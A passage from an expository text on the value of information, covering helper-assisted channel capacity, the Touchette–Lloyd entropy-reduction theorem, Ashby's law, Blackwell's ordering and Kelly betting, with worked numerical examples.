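Lapidoth and Marti (2020), in *Encoder-Assisted Communications over Additive Noise Channels*, found that if the noise is Gaussian and the sender's average power is limited, the capacity is exactly

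C₀ + R,

where C₀ is the capacity without help. If the signal is 15 times as powerful as the noise, C₀ is 2 bits per use, and a helper that sends one bit per use raises it to 3.

The method, called flash helping, uses the entire description on a very small part of the noise. Suppose the sender uses the channel 1,000 times and the helper has 1,000 bits. The helper describes a single noise value to about 1,000 binary places and ignores the rest. The sender subtracts this description from its signal, so almost all of the noise in that use cancels out. The receiver can then distinguish about 2^1000 levels of the signal, so that use carries about 1,000 bits. The other 999 uses carry 2 bits each, as they would without help. The total is close to 3,000 bits, or about 3 per use.

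Cancelling the noise takes power, but the sender has to do it only once in 1,000 uses, so it hardly affects the average. Merhav (2020), in *On Error Exponents of Encoder–Assisted Communication Systems*, analyzes a version in which the helper describes a fraction τ of the noise values, using R/τ bits for each. Apart from a safety margin for unusually large noise, the uses with help carry about

R + (τ/2) log₂(signal power/noise power)

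bits for each use of the channel overall. As τ shrinks, the second term disappears, and the result depends only on how much the helper can send. Merhav also found that at any rate below R, the sender can make the chance of error fall as fast as desired as the transmission gets longer. The help therefore works much like a separate, error-free link from the sender to the receiver that carries R bits per use.

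To see why help cannot add more than R bits, suppose the receiver gets the helper's description T too. This cannot lower the capacity, and T reveals nothing about the message because it depends only on the noise. Once we know T and the message, we also know the signal, so the only remaining uncertainty about the output is the uncertainty about the noise. Over N uses,

I(M;Yᴺ|T) = H(Yᴺ|T) − H(Zᴺ|T),

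where M is the message, Yᴺ and Zᴺ are the outputs and the noise values over all N uses, and H is now the version of entropy for continuous variables. The description can reduce the uncertainty about the noise by at most N·R bits. It cannot make the output more uncertain than it could be without help, because the signal and the noise are independent once we know T, and the sum of their average powers is no greater than before. So the difference between the two terms can grow by at most N·R bits.

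On a Gaussian channel, the sender already makes the output as varied as its power allows, so the description can only reduce the noise. With a lock, the description can make the outcome much more varied. An agent that has the password can raise the entropy of the small lock's outcome from 1.54 bits under random actions to 8.01 bits.

On these channels, helping the receiver adds as much capacity as helping the sender. *The Additive Noise Channel with a Helper* (2019) shows that a helper that describes additive noise to the receiver typically raises capacity by exactly the rate of its link, the maximum under Jafar's theorem. The gain is no larger if the helper also knows the message. Loyka and Merhav (2023) report the same capacity, C₀ + R, whether the help goes to the sender, the receiver or both.

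### Help that depends on the goal

The one-for-one result for Gaussian noise can fail if the helper knows the message and the sender can use its help. Lapidoth, Wang and Yan (2023), in *Message-Cognizant Assistance and Feedback for the Gaussian Channel*, studied a helper that knows both the noise and the message and sends the same description to the sender and the receiver. If S is the ratio of signal power to noise power, the capacity is

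½ log₂(1 + S + 2√(S(1 − 2^(−2R)))) + R.

Without the square root, this would be C₀ + R. The extra term appears because several signals can represent the same message, and the helper can pick one that resembles the noise. The signal and the noise then reinforce each other instead of adding up at random.

Knowing the message helps most when the helper can send only a few bits. If the signal and noise have equal power, C₀ is 0.5 bits. A helper that knows only the noise and sends 0.01 bits per use raises the capacity to 0.51. If it also knows the message, the capacity is 0.59, so each bit of help adds about 9 bits of capacity. Like the facilitator in the earlier examples with two senders, this helper can add far more capacity than the number of bits it sends because its advice depends on the message.

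A helper that knows the message corresponds to an agent that chooses what to observe based on its goal. If its sensor is small, the agent might check one part of the environment for one goal and a different part for another. Lapidoth and Wang showed that letting the help depend on the message can raise capacity, even if only the sender gets the help and the helper sees each state only when it occurs.

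For some kinds of noise, however, knowing the message makes no difference. Suppose the signal and the noise are whole numbers from 0 to m − 1, and the output is their sum, starting again at 0 after m − 1. The exclusive-or environment is the case with m = 2. Lapidoth, Wang and Yan (2023), in *State-Dependent Channels with a Message-Cognizant Helper*, proved that if the helper knows the message and advises both the sender and the receiver, the capacity is

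log₂ m − H(O) + R,

where O is the noise. The capacity without help is log₂ m − H(O), so the help adds exactly R bits.

A helper that knows only the noise and advises only the sender can match this limit, as long as R is no greater than H(O) and the helper sees the noise in advance. In the exclusive-or environment with a hidden bit that is 1 a tenth of the time, the capacity without help is 0.531 bits per use. A complete description of the hidden bits takes about 0.469 bits each. If the helper can send only 0.0469 bits per use, it can describe every tenth hidden bit in full. The sender then gets one bit through on those uses and 0.531 bits on each of the others, for an average of 0.578 bits per use, which is 0.0469 bits more than without help.

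## The limit on reducing entropy: the Touchette–Lloyd theorem

Some agents only need to make the world more predictable. A thermostat, for example, narrows the range of temperatures in a room. The hidden variable is now the initial state of the environment, X. The agent takes an action A, which may depend on X, and the environment moves to a final state Y with probability P(Y|X,A). We can measure the agent's success by the drop in entropy, H(X) − H(Y).

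In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd published a limit on this drop that holds in every environment:

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A).

I(X;A) is the information that the agent's action carries about the initial state. The baseline B is the largest drop in entropy that any blind policy can achieve from any initial distribution of X. Each bit of information about the state can therefore remove at most one bit of entropy beyond the baseline.

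This limit differs from the similar one-for-one rule because the blind agent that sets the baseline can start "from any initial distribution", which may be much easier than the sighted agent's starting distribution.

The theorem needs a baseline because some environments become more orderly even when the agent has no information about them. *Information-Theoretic Aspects in the Control of Dynamical Systems* (Touchette, 2000) gives the example of a signalman at a railway junction. If the junction can connect only one of eight incoming tracks at a time, the signalman needs 3 bits per train to know which track to connect. If the tracks merge, every train ends up on the same line and the signalman needs no information.

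The theorem covers one observation followed by one action. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) presents it as a limit on a single closed-loop actuation and treats repeated actions separately.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A forerunner of the theorem is the law of requisite variety, which the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s while studying regulation in biology. Variety is the number of different possibilities in a set, or the logarithm of that number. Suppose a regulator faces eight possible disturbances and has only two responses. It must use the same response for at least four of the disturbances. If different disturbances met with the same response always lead to different outcomes, at least four outcomes remain possible. The regulator can therefore reduce the variety from 3 bits to 2 at best.

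Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general form as

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses) − K,

where K is the variety that the environment absorbs by itself, as a thick wall absorbs changes in temperature. K plays the same role as the baseline B. People often quote the law without it, as a requirement that a controller have at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Principia Cybernetica rejects that version, using the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements. Those two actions are usually enough for it to find food and avoid poisons in a complicated environment.

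The Touchette–Lloyd theorem replaces the variety of the responses with I(X;A), which is never larger and may be much smaller. An agent that chooses among eight responses by rolling an eight-sided die has 3 bits of variety, but its responses carry no information about the disturbance, so the theorem limits it to the baseline.

Ashby's *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958) relates the law to Shannon's theorem about a correction channel, in which an observer compares the message sent with the message received and tells the receiver how to fix the errors. The line described earlier carries 1,000 digits a second and gets 1% of them wrong, so the observer has to send about 81 bits of corrections a second.

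### The proof

The original proof treated the environment, the agent and everything else they affect as one closed system whose total entropy stays constant. In 2004, Touchette and Lloyd gave a simpler proof, based mainly on the idea that once we know which action a sighted agent took, we can treat the agent as blind.

Consider only the cases in which the agent takes a particular action a. In these cases the initial state has the distribution P(x|a), which is usually narrower than P(x), because the agent takes this action only when it sees certain things. The environment then responds to a. Exactly the same thing would happen if a blind agent always took action a and the initial state had the distribution P(x|a) from the start. Since B covers every initial distribution, it covers this one:

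H(X|A=a) − H(Y|A=a) ≤ B.

Averaging over the agent's actions gives

H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ B.

Now add I(X;A), which equals H(X) − H(X|A), to both sides:

H(X) − H(Y|A) ≤ B + I(X;A).

Finally, H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A), because someone who does not know the action is on average at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does. Replacing H(Y|A) with H(Y) therefore cannot increase the left side, which proves the theorem.

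The same fact about uncertainty shows that a blind agent gains nothing by randomizing. If it chooses among several actions at random, the entropy of the final state is at least the average of the entropies those actions would produce on their own, so at least one of them would do at least as well alone. For example, a bit that is 1 with probability 0.1 has 0.469 bits of entropy. Leaving it alone or flipping it preserves this entropy, but tossing a fair coin to decide whether to flip it raises the entropy to 1 bit. So to find the baseline, we only need to check policies that always take the same action.

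### A tighter limit

The last step of the proof gives away H(Y) − H(Y|A), which is the mutual information I(Y;A). If we keep it, we get a tighter limit:

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A) − I(Y;A).

The new term is the information that the final state still carries about the agent's action. To remove as much entropy as possible, an agent has to respond differently to different initial states but make them all end up the same way. If the final state shows which action the agent took, some of the variety in the initial states remains.

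A low H(Y|A) means only that someone who knows the action can predict the final state. Touchette and Lloyd point out that this is not enough for control, because the state may be as uncertain as before to anyone who doesn't know the action.

### A guessing game with five bits

*Proof Explained*, a tutorial on the theorem, works through a game in which a computer picks a string of five bits at random. The player may see some of the bits before entering a guess. If the guess matches the string, the string becomes 00000. Otherwise it stays the same.

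To find the baseline, suppose the player always guesses 11111. This turns 11111 into 00000 and leaves every other string alone, so it merges two possibilities into one. That can remove at most 1 bit of entropy, and it removes exactly 1 bit when 00000 and 11111 each have probability 1/2. The same reasoning applies to every other guess except 00000, which changes nothing, so B = 1.

In the actual game, all 32 strings are equally likely and the initial entropy is 5 bits. A blind player who guesses 11111 raises the probability of 00000 from 1/32 to 2/32 and eliminates 11111, which lowers the entropy only to 4.94 bits. A player who sees the first few bits can copy them and fill in the rest with 1s. If the player sees two bits, for example, the guess is 00111, 01111, 10111 or 11111. Each of these four strings becomes 00000 when it comes up, so the probability of 00000 rises to 5/32.

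| Bits seen | Final entropy, H(Y) | Entropy removed | Limit, B + I(X;A) | Final entropy if we know the guess, H(Y\|A) | Information about the guess in the final string, I(Y;A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 1 | 4.94 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 2 | 3.94 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 3 | 2.94 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 4 | 1.94 | 2.17 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 5 | 0.94 | 1.89 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

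The fifth bit alone removes 2.83 bits of entropy. The theorem allows this because it limits the total removed, not each bit's contribution. A player who has seen four bits has removed only 2.17 bits of entropy, well below the limit of 5, and the fifth bit makes up most of the shortfall. A player who sees all five bits removes 4.94 bits more than the blind player.

The last two columns show why the first four bits seem to lower the final entropy so little. If we know the guess, each of them lowers it by exactly 1 bit. But a wrong guess leaves the string unchanged, so the variety in the digits that the player saw and copied remains in the final string. For example, if the string is 10110 and a player who sees the first four bits guesses wrong, 10110 stays on the screen, and anyone can tell from it that the guess was 10111.

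With the fifth bit, every guess is right and every string becomes 00000, so the entropy of the final string falls by 2.83 bits to zero. Of those bits, 0.94 were uncertainty that remained for someone who knew the guess, and 1.89 were information that the final string revealed about the guess.

### Environments that lower, preserve or raise entropy

In some environments, the baseline accounts for all of the entropy reduction. Suppose every five-bit string becomes 00000 whatever the agent does. Then B = 5, and no observation can improve on it. Someone who saw only the strings before and after might think a skilled agent was at work. The baseline is also 5 if one action resets the string and all the others leave it unchanged, because a blind agent can always take the action that resets it.

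In other environments, each action only rearranges the states, so that different initial states always lead to different final ones. The exclusive-or environment is one of these, because leaving a bit alone and flipping it both preserve its entropy. The baseline is then zero, and an agent can remove entropy only by using information. The tighter limit also becomes an equality:

H(X) − H(Y) = I(X;A) − I(Y;A).

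For example, suppose a bit is 1 with probability 0.2, and a sensor misreads it one time in ten. The reading carries 0.358 bits of information about the bit. An agent that flips the bit whenever the reading is 1 lowers its entropy from 0.722 to 0.469 bits, a drop of only 0.253. The difference, 0.105 bits, is the information that the final bit carries about whether the agent flipped it. The final bit is 1 only when the sensor has made a mistake, and most mistakes are readings of 1 because the bit is usually 0, so a final 1 makes it more likely that the agent flipped the bit.

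An agent can also waste information by relying too much on its sensor. Touchette and Lloyd consider a controller that tries to move an object to position zero by measuring its position and subtracting the reading. Suppose the position and the sensor's error are Gaussian with the same variance. The reading then carries half a bit of information about the position. But if the controller subtracts the whole reading, only the sensor's error remains, which is as uncertain as the original position, so the controller removes no entropy.

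If the agent subtracts only half the reading, the final position has half the variance of the initial position. This removes half a bit of entropy, the most the theorem allows. In general, the best fraction to subtract is P/(P + N), where P is the variance of the initial position and N is the variance of the error. The final position is then independent of the reading, and therefore of the action.

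A sensor that divides the range into equal cells does not have this problem. Suppose an object is equally likely to be anywhere on a track, and the sensor reports which eighth it is in. The reading carries 3 bits. If the controller shifts the object by the distance from the center of that eighth to the target, the object ends up somewhere in an interval one-eighth as long as the track, so its entropy falls by all 3 bits.

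In some environments, mistakes add entropy. *Proof Explained* describes a harsher version of the guessing game, in which a wrong guess replaces the string with a random one of the 31 strings other than 00000. The baseline is now zero, because a blind player does best when the starting string is certain and they guess it, which leaves the entropy at 0. If all strings are equally likely, a player who sees four bits removes 1.52 bits of entropy, compared with 2.17 in the original game. A player who sees all five removes 5 bits, which equals the limit.

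With continuous quantities, the baseline can be negative. Touchette and Lloyd give the example of the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with rx(1 − x). For many values of r the map is chaotic, so nearby values spread apart. On average, each step stretches a short interval of possible values by a factor of 2^λ, where λ is a positive number that depends on r. The controller acts by making small changes to r. If λ is positive for every r it can use, a blind controller can only slow the growth of entropy. Its best choice is the r with the smallest λ, which gives a baseline of −λ. To keep the entropy from rising, a controller must therefore obtain at least λ bits of information at each step.

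In 2004, Touchette and Lloyd simulated about 10,000 trajectories under a standard method for controlling chaos. At r = 3.7825, λ is about 0.59 bits, so the controlled values must spread over an interval at least 2^0.59 ≈ 1.5 times as wide as the smallest interval the sensor can distinguish. This limit held at all four target points they tested. The controller came close to the limit when its sensor reported which small interval the value was in, but not when the sensor added Gaussian noise.

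### Why the baseline covers every initial distribution

The inequality is false if we define the baseline as a blind agent that faces the same initial distribution as the sighted agent, although this comparison would be more natural.

In the harsher guessing game, suppose the string is equally likely to be 10101 or 01010, so the initial entropy is 1 bit. A player who learns which one it is can guess correctly every time, and so removes 1 bit. A blind player does best by guessing one of the two. The guess is right half the time, and otherwise the string becomes a random one of 31, so the final entropy is

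1 + ½ log₂ 31 ≈ 3.48 bits.

The blind player has therefore added 2.48 bits of entropy. A player who observed one bit removes 1 bit. This would be impossible if the theorem held with the blind player's result as the baseline, because a player who observed one bit would then always add at least 2.48 − 1 = 1.48 bits.

So the observed bit is worth 3.48 bits when both players start from the same distribution, and more if the strings are longer. With 1,000-bit strings, the blind player ends up with about 501 bits of entropy and the sighted player with none.

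Touchette found a similar problem with a particle in a box. Suppose the particle is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 positions, so the initial entropy is 10 bits. The agent can push a piston left or right. If it pushes left, a particle in the left half ends up at the far left, but a particle in the right half can end up anywhere in the box. Pushing right does the same with the sides reversed.

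A blind agent that pushes left compresses the particle half the time, and removes about 4 bits of entropy. An agent that knows which half the particle is in can always push in whichever direction compresses the particle. The particle then ends up at one end or the other, which leaves 1 bit of entropy, so this agent removes 9 bits. One observed bit therefore adds about 5 bits to the entropy removed. The gain is about half the logarithm of the number of positions, so it grows without limit as the box gets larger, as in Jafar's channel with even and odd inputs.

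The theorem still holds because the baseline must include the case where the particle starts in a known half of the box. Such a particle has 9 bits of entropy, and a blind agent that pushes the right way removes all of them. The baseline is therefore 9 bits and the limit is 9 + 1 = 10 bits. The sighted agent removes 9 bits, which is within the limit. The tighter limit is exactly 9 bits, because the direction of the agent's push can be inferred from the particle's final position.

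Touchette also noted that for a particular agent, the baseline does not have to cover every conceivable distribution. The proof uses only the distributions P(x|a) that remain possible once we know the agent's action, so a baseline that covers those and the initial distribution is enough.

*Proof Explained* raises the question of whether the theorem has a version for individual strings, with Kolmogorov complexity in place of entropy. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. One commenter sketched a counterexample to a natural version. Suppose we count an action as blind if it shares fewer than 10 bits of information with the initial string. Imagine an environment that leaves every string unchanged, except that it turns one particular string, with a complexity of 1,000 bits, into zeros when the agent takes a particular action that shares 10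 bits with that string. Blind actions change nothing, so the baseline reduction is zero, but this action reduces the string's complexity by nearly 1,000 bits while sharing only 10 bits with it.

### A lock in front of a memory

The password example, in which seeing 50 bits raises an agent's capacity by a million, shows that we may learn little from the theorem when the baseline is large. We can adapt the example to entropy by protecting a memory of N random bits with a random n-bit password. The environment's state consists of the password and the memory's contents, so its entropy is n + N. The agent acts by guessing the password. A correct guess sets the whole memory to zero and leaves the password unchanged, while a wrong guess changes nothing.

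With a 50-bit password and a million-bit memory, a blind agent guesses the password correctly one time in 2^50, so it removes about a billionth of a bit of entropy. An agent that sees the password removes a million bits, which is 2^50 times as much.

The gain is much larger than in the small lock described earlier, because a wrong guess here leaves the memory full of random bits, while a wrong guess at the lock always leads to the same "closed" outcome.

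The theorem allows the gain because the baseline covers an environment whose password is certain from the start. A blind agent that always enters this password removes a million bits, so B = 1,000,000 and the limit is 1,000,050. This limit is correct, but it gives almost no idea of how much the observation helped, because the theorem limits only what the agent can add to the baseline, which already includes the million bits removed by entering the right password.

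The tighter limit here is exactly a million bits. The agent's guess shares 50 bits of information with the initial state. Since the password never changes, the guess shares the same 50 bits with the final state, and the two terms cancel. If a correct guess erased the password as well as the memory, the sighted agent would remove all 1,000,050 bits.

Touchette's narrower baseline is more useful when the agent sees only part of the password. Suppose it sees 10 of the 50 bits. It still has to guess the other 40, so its best guess removes only about 0.0000009 bits on average. The limit is about 10 bits if the baseline covers only the distributions this agent can face, compared with 1,000,010 bits under the full baseline.

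The theorem is compatible with the earlier result that each observed bit can roughly double an agent's capacity, because the two compare the sighted agent with different blind agents. In the capacity results, both agents face the same random password, while in the theorem the blind agent may face a password that is certain.

We can see this by making both comparisons for both measures. In the capacity comparisons, the agent sends a million-bit message through the lock, as in Wentworth's example. In the entropy comparisons, it clears a million-bit memory.

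| Measure | What the blind agent faces | Blind agent | Sighted agent | Gain from 50 observed bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | A random password | 0.0000000009 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Capacity | A password that is certain | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Entropy removed | A random password | 0.0000000009 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Entropy removed | A password that is certain | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

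For capacity, the gain in the second comparison is at most zero in every environment. We saw earlier that the sighted capacity is at most the average of C_o, the capacity when everyone knows the hidden variable's value. That average cannot exceed the largest C_o, which a blind agent can reach if the hidden variable is certain to have the corresponding value. Observation can, however, raise entropy reduction above even the most favorable baseline. In the exclusive-or environment, for example, the baseline is zero, but an agent that sees a fair hidden bit removes 1 bit.

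The theorem is therefore most informative when no single action can remove much entropy from any initial distribution. If every action only rearranges the states, a blind agent can't remove entropy from any initial distribution, so the baseline is zero. One observed bit then adds at most one bit of entropy reduction, even when the blind and sighted agents start from the same distribution. The lock is different because a correct guess reduces the 2^1,000,000 possible contents of the memory to one.

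## The value of a bit in expected utility and in growth of wealth

Capacity and entropy reduction take no account of how much an agent prefers one outcome to another. If the agent has a utility function, we can measure an observation by how much it raises the best expected utility the agent can achieve. Ronald Howard developed this idea in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*, which appears in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984). The value of an observation is

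best expected utility with the observation − best expected utility without it.

This value is never negative, because the agent can always ignore what it sees.

In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract. Its cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. With no further information, the company should bid 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost in advance would add only 1/96. Learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96, because the company could then bid just below it whenever it exceeded the company's expected cost.

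The two facts contain similar amounts of information, but knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost. The rival bid has twice the range of the cost, so specifying it to the same precision takes one more bit. To the nearest hundredth, the rival bid takes about 7.6 bits and the cost about 6.6. Learning both facts would add 29/96, which is more than the sum of their separate values.

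There is no general limit on utility per bit. Suppose a safe contains something worth V, its combination is n random binary digits, and the agent has one try. A blind agent gets V × 2^(−n) on average, and an agent that sees the combination gets V, so the observation is worth

V(1 − 2^(−n)).

If a safe contains $1 million and its combination is ten binary digits, learning the combination is worth $999,023 to an agent who gets one guess, or about $100,000 per bit. If the safe contained twice as much money, the same ten bits would be worth twice as much.

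### Ranking observations

Even for a single hidden variable, the number of bits does not determine which of two observations is better. Suppose O is a fair hidden bit. One sensor always gives a reading, which is right 90% of the time, so it carries 0.531 bits. A second sensor shows O correctly 60% of the time and otherwise stays blank, so it carries 0.6 bits.

If the agent earns 1 for guessing O correctly and 0 otherwise, it earns 0.9 on average with the first sensor and 0.8 with the second. If a wrong guess instead loses 100, but the agent may decline to guess and earn 0, the first sensor becomes useless because its readings are never reliable enough to act on. The second is worth 0.6, because the agent can guess when it is certain and decline otherwise.

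In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell showed that one observation is at least as good as another in every decision problem exactly when the second is a garbled copy of the first. This means that someone could produce the second by adding noise to the first, without looking at the hidden variable again. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds a third equivalent condition, that every strategy available with the second observation is also available with the first.

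Half of the proof is easy, because an agent with the first observation can add the noise itself and then act as it would have with the second. For the other half, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses a geometric argument. We can describe a policy by listing the probability of each action for each value of the hidden variable. The lists that an agent can achieve with the first observation form a convex set. If the second observation is not a garbled copy of the first, an agent that announces the second observation has a list outside this set. Some plane separates that list from the set, and we can use the plane's coefficients as the utilities of a decision problem in which the second observation is more useful.

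Neither of the two sensors is a garbled copy of the other, so Blackwell's ordering does not rank them. By the data processing inequality, garbling cannot add information, so an observation that is better in every problem has at least as many bits. But an observation with more bits is not always better in every problem. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) explains that its value also depends on how much of the information is relevant to the decision. A complete ranking is possible for a narrower set of decisions. Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano (2016) found one for investors in markets without arbitrage, and it agrees with Blackwell's ordering whenever Blackwell's ordering ranks two observations.

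### A limit for utilities between 0 and 1

The safe can make a bit arbitrarily valuable only because its contents can be worth any amount. If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, the value of an observation W is at most

√(I/2),

where I is the mutual information between W and O in nats. A nat is the unit we get by using natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.693 nats.

To derive this limit, we can again compare a sighted agent with its blind version, which takes each action equally often but ignores O. The actions and hidden variable have the joint distribution P(A,O) for the sighted agent and P(A)P(O) for the blind version. Since utilities lie between 0 and 1, the two expected utilities differ by at most the total variation distance between these distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information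 theory, limits this distance to √(D/2), where D is the KL divergence in nats. Here D is I(A;O), so

utility of the sighted agent − utility of its blind version ≤ √(I(A;O)/2).

The best blind policy does at least as well as this blind version, and I(A;O) is at most I(W;O) by the data processing inequality. The value of the observation is therefore at most √(I(W;O)/2).

A weak signal about a fair coin nearly reaches this limit. Suppose the agent earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise, and the signal is right with probability ½ + ε. The signal raises the agent's expected utility by ε. When ε is small, the signal carries about 2ε² nats, so the limit is about √(2ε²/2) = ε.

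| Accuracy of the signal | Information in bits | Gain in expected utility | Limit on the gain | Gain per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 0.00000289 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 347 |
| 51% | 0.000289 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 35 |
| 60% | 0.0290 | 0.1 | 0.1003 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 0.4 | 0.429 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.589 | 0.5 |

The gain per bit grows without limit as the signal gets weaker, as it did for the facilitator who advised two senders. But an agent that collects many weak signals cannot get this gain per bit from all of them. If it follows the majority of 10,000 independent signals, each right 51% of the time, it guesses correctly about 97.7% of the time. The first signal is worth 0.01, but all 10,000 together are worth only 0.477.

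### When a weak signal changes nothing

With a fair coin, the agent is indifferent between its two guesses, so even a slight hint can settle which one it makes. Suppose instead that O is 1 only one time in ten. An agent that always guesses 0 is right 90% of the time. If a sensor with 60% accuracy reads 1, the probability that O is 1 rises only to 14%, so the agent should still guess 0. A sensor is worth nothing here unless its accuracy exceeds 90%, even though at 90% it carries 0.211 bits about O.

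Whitmeyer (2024) explains in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that when an agent has a finite number of actions worth considering, each is best for a range of beliefs. If the agent's initial belief is well inside one of these ranges, a signal that moves that belief only slightly cannot change the best action.

In 1984, Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that, under certain conditions, the marginal value of information is zero when an agent has none. Their result also covers agents who can adjust their actions gradually. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) represents the amount of information by a number θ, such as hours of market research, with θ = 0 giving no information. The theorem assumes finitely many hidden states and signals, and signal probabilities that change smoothly at θ = 0. It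 also assumes that as θ approaches 0, the agent's best response to every signal approaches a₀, the action it would take with no information.

To see why, note that a₀ is already the best action without information, so small adjustments to it have no first-order effect on expected utility. Only the change in the signal probabilities could matter. If q′(y|o) is the rate at which the probability of signal y changes when the hidden variable is o, the marginal value is

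Σₒ p(o) u(a₀,o) Σ_y q′(y|o).

For each o, the signal probabilities always add up to 1, so their rates of change add up to 0. The whole expression is therefore zero.

If larger amounts of information are worth something, its marginal value must rise at some point. Chade and Schlee mention that an agent facing a fixed price per unit would therefore buy either no information or a substantial amount.

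The result depends on how the signal improves. In the problem where O is 1 one time in ten, suppose a detector reveals O with probability θ and otherwise stays blank. It provides 0.469θ bits and raises the agent's chance of guessing correctly by 0.1θ, or about 0.21 per bit, however small θ is. The theorem does not apply because a reading of 1 leaves no doubt about O, even if the detector rarely works, so the agent's response to that reading does not approach a₀ as θ approaches 0. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives a condition on the signals alone that makes the marginal value zero for every agent. If the condition fails, the marginal value is positive for some payoff function.

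### Kelly's gambler

In one important setting, the value of a weak signal exactly matches its information. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagines a gambler who receives tips over a private wire and reinvests all winnings. We can measure the gambler's success by the growth rate, the average log₂ of the factor by which each bet multiplies wealth. A growth rate of 1 means that wealth doubles with each bet.

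Suppose two horses are equally likely to win, and a bookmaker pays $2 for every $1 bet on the winner. Without a tip, the best possible growth rate is zero. If a tip is right 90% of the time, the gambler should put 90% of the money on the horse it names and 10% on the other. Wealth is then multiplied by 1.8 when the tip is right and by 0.2 when it is wrong, so the growth rate is

0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2 = 0.531.

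This is exactly the number of bits the tip carries. The gambler could have higher expected wealth by betting everything on the horse the tip names. But the gambler would then lose everything after a single wrong tip, and the chance of surviving 100 races would be about 1 in 38,000.

Now suppose one horse is the favorite and wins 90% of the time, while the bookmaker still pays $2 for either horse. A tip again names the winner 90% of the time, whichever horse wins. The winner is the same kind of hidden bit as in the guessing problem, where a 90% accurate sensor was worthless.

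| What the gambler knows | How often | Stake on the favorite | Stake on the other horse | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tip | – | 90% | 10% | 0.531 |
| Tip names the favorite | 82% | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0.905 |
| Tip names the other horse | 18% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The average growth rate with the tip is 0.82 × 0.905 = 0.742, which is 0.211 higher than without it. This increase equals the full 0.211 bits of information in the tip, even though the tip never makes the other horse more likely to win than the favorite. Someone who only has to name the winner can ignore the tip, but the gambler uses it to decide how much to stake on each horse.

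### Why the logarithm makes the difference

Suppose horse i wins with probability pᵢ and pays oᵢ dollars per dollar bet, and the gambler puts a share bᵢ of the money on it. The growth rate is Σ pᵢ log₂(bᵢoᵢ), which we can rewrite as

Σ pᵢ log₂ oᵢ − H(p) − D(p‖b).

Only the last term depends on the bets, and it is zero when the share bet on each horse equals that horse's probability of winning. The gambler should therefore bet in these proportions whatever the odds, as long as the track does not keep part of the money. A gambler who still bets in proportion to the original probabilities after a tip has changed them loses growth equal to the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones. Averaged over all tips, this loss is the mutual information between the tip and the winner, which is therefore the growth the tip adds.

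The same logarithm appears in forecast scoring. In *Rational Inattention*, Polson and Zantedeschi (2025) derive Shannon entropy from a scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts and depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

Kelly used the logarithm of wealth because each bet multiplies wealth by some factor, not because he assumed that the gambler's satisfaction grows with the logarithm. Over repeated bets, the logarithms of these factors add up, so the law of large numbers applies to their sum. With probability 1, a gambler who maximizes the growth rate eventually gets ahead of anyone who keeps to a different division of the stakes, and stays ahead.

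Kelly contrasts this with a gambler who may bet $1 a week but may not reinvest the winnings. This gambler should put the whole dollar on the horse with the highest expected return. In the race between equal horses, a tip that is right 51% of the time carries 0.000289 bits and adds 2 cents a week on average, or about $69 per bit. The same tip raises the growth rate of a gambler who reinvests by only 0.000289, which is again its number of bits.

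### A limit for any market

Barron and Cover extended Kelly's result to any market in which an investor divides money among assets in *A Bound on the Financial Value of Information* (1988). They proved that side information raises the growth rate of wealth by at most its mutual information with the asset returns, so each bit can at most double the investor's wealth.

They first consider an investor who believes the returns have distribution G when they really have distribution F. Let S_F and S_G be the factors by which wealth grows under the best portfolios for F and for G, and let f and g be the probability densities. The growth lost through the mistaken belief is

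E_F[log₂(S_F/S_G)] = E_F[log₂((S_F/S_G)(g/f))] + D(F‖G),

where E_F is an average under F. Since the logarithm is concave, the first term on the right is at most the logarithm of E_F[(S_F/S_G)(g/f)], which equals E_G[S_F/S_G]. This average is at most 1, because otherwise someone who believed G could improve on the best portfolio for G by moving a little money toward the other one. The first term is therefore at most zero, and the loss is at most D(F‖G).

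An investor without side information acts on the overall distribution of returns, P(X), even though the true distribution given the information y is P(X|y). Averaging the divergence between the two over all values of y gives the mutual information between the returns and the side information.

Horse races reach this limit, but in other markets information can be useless. Barron and Cover give the example of one stock that always keeps its value and another that falls, with equal probability, to either ½ or ¾ of its price. Learning in advance which fall will occur provides 1 bit, but the investor should avoid the second stock either way.

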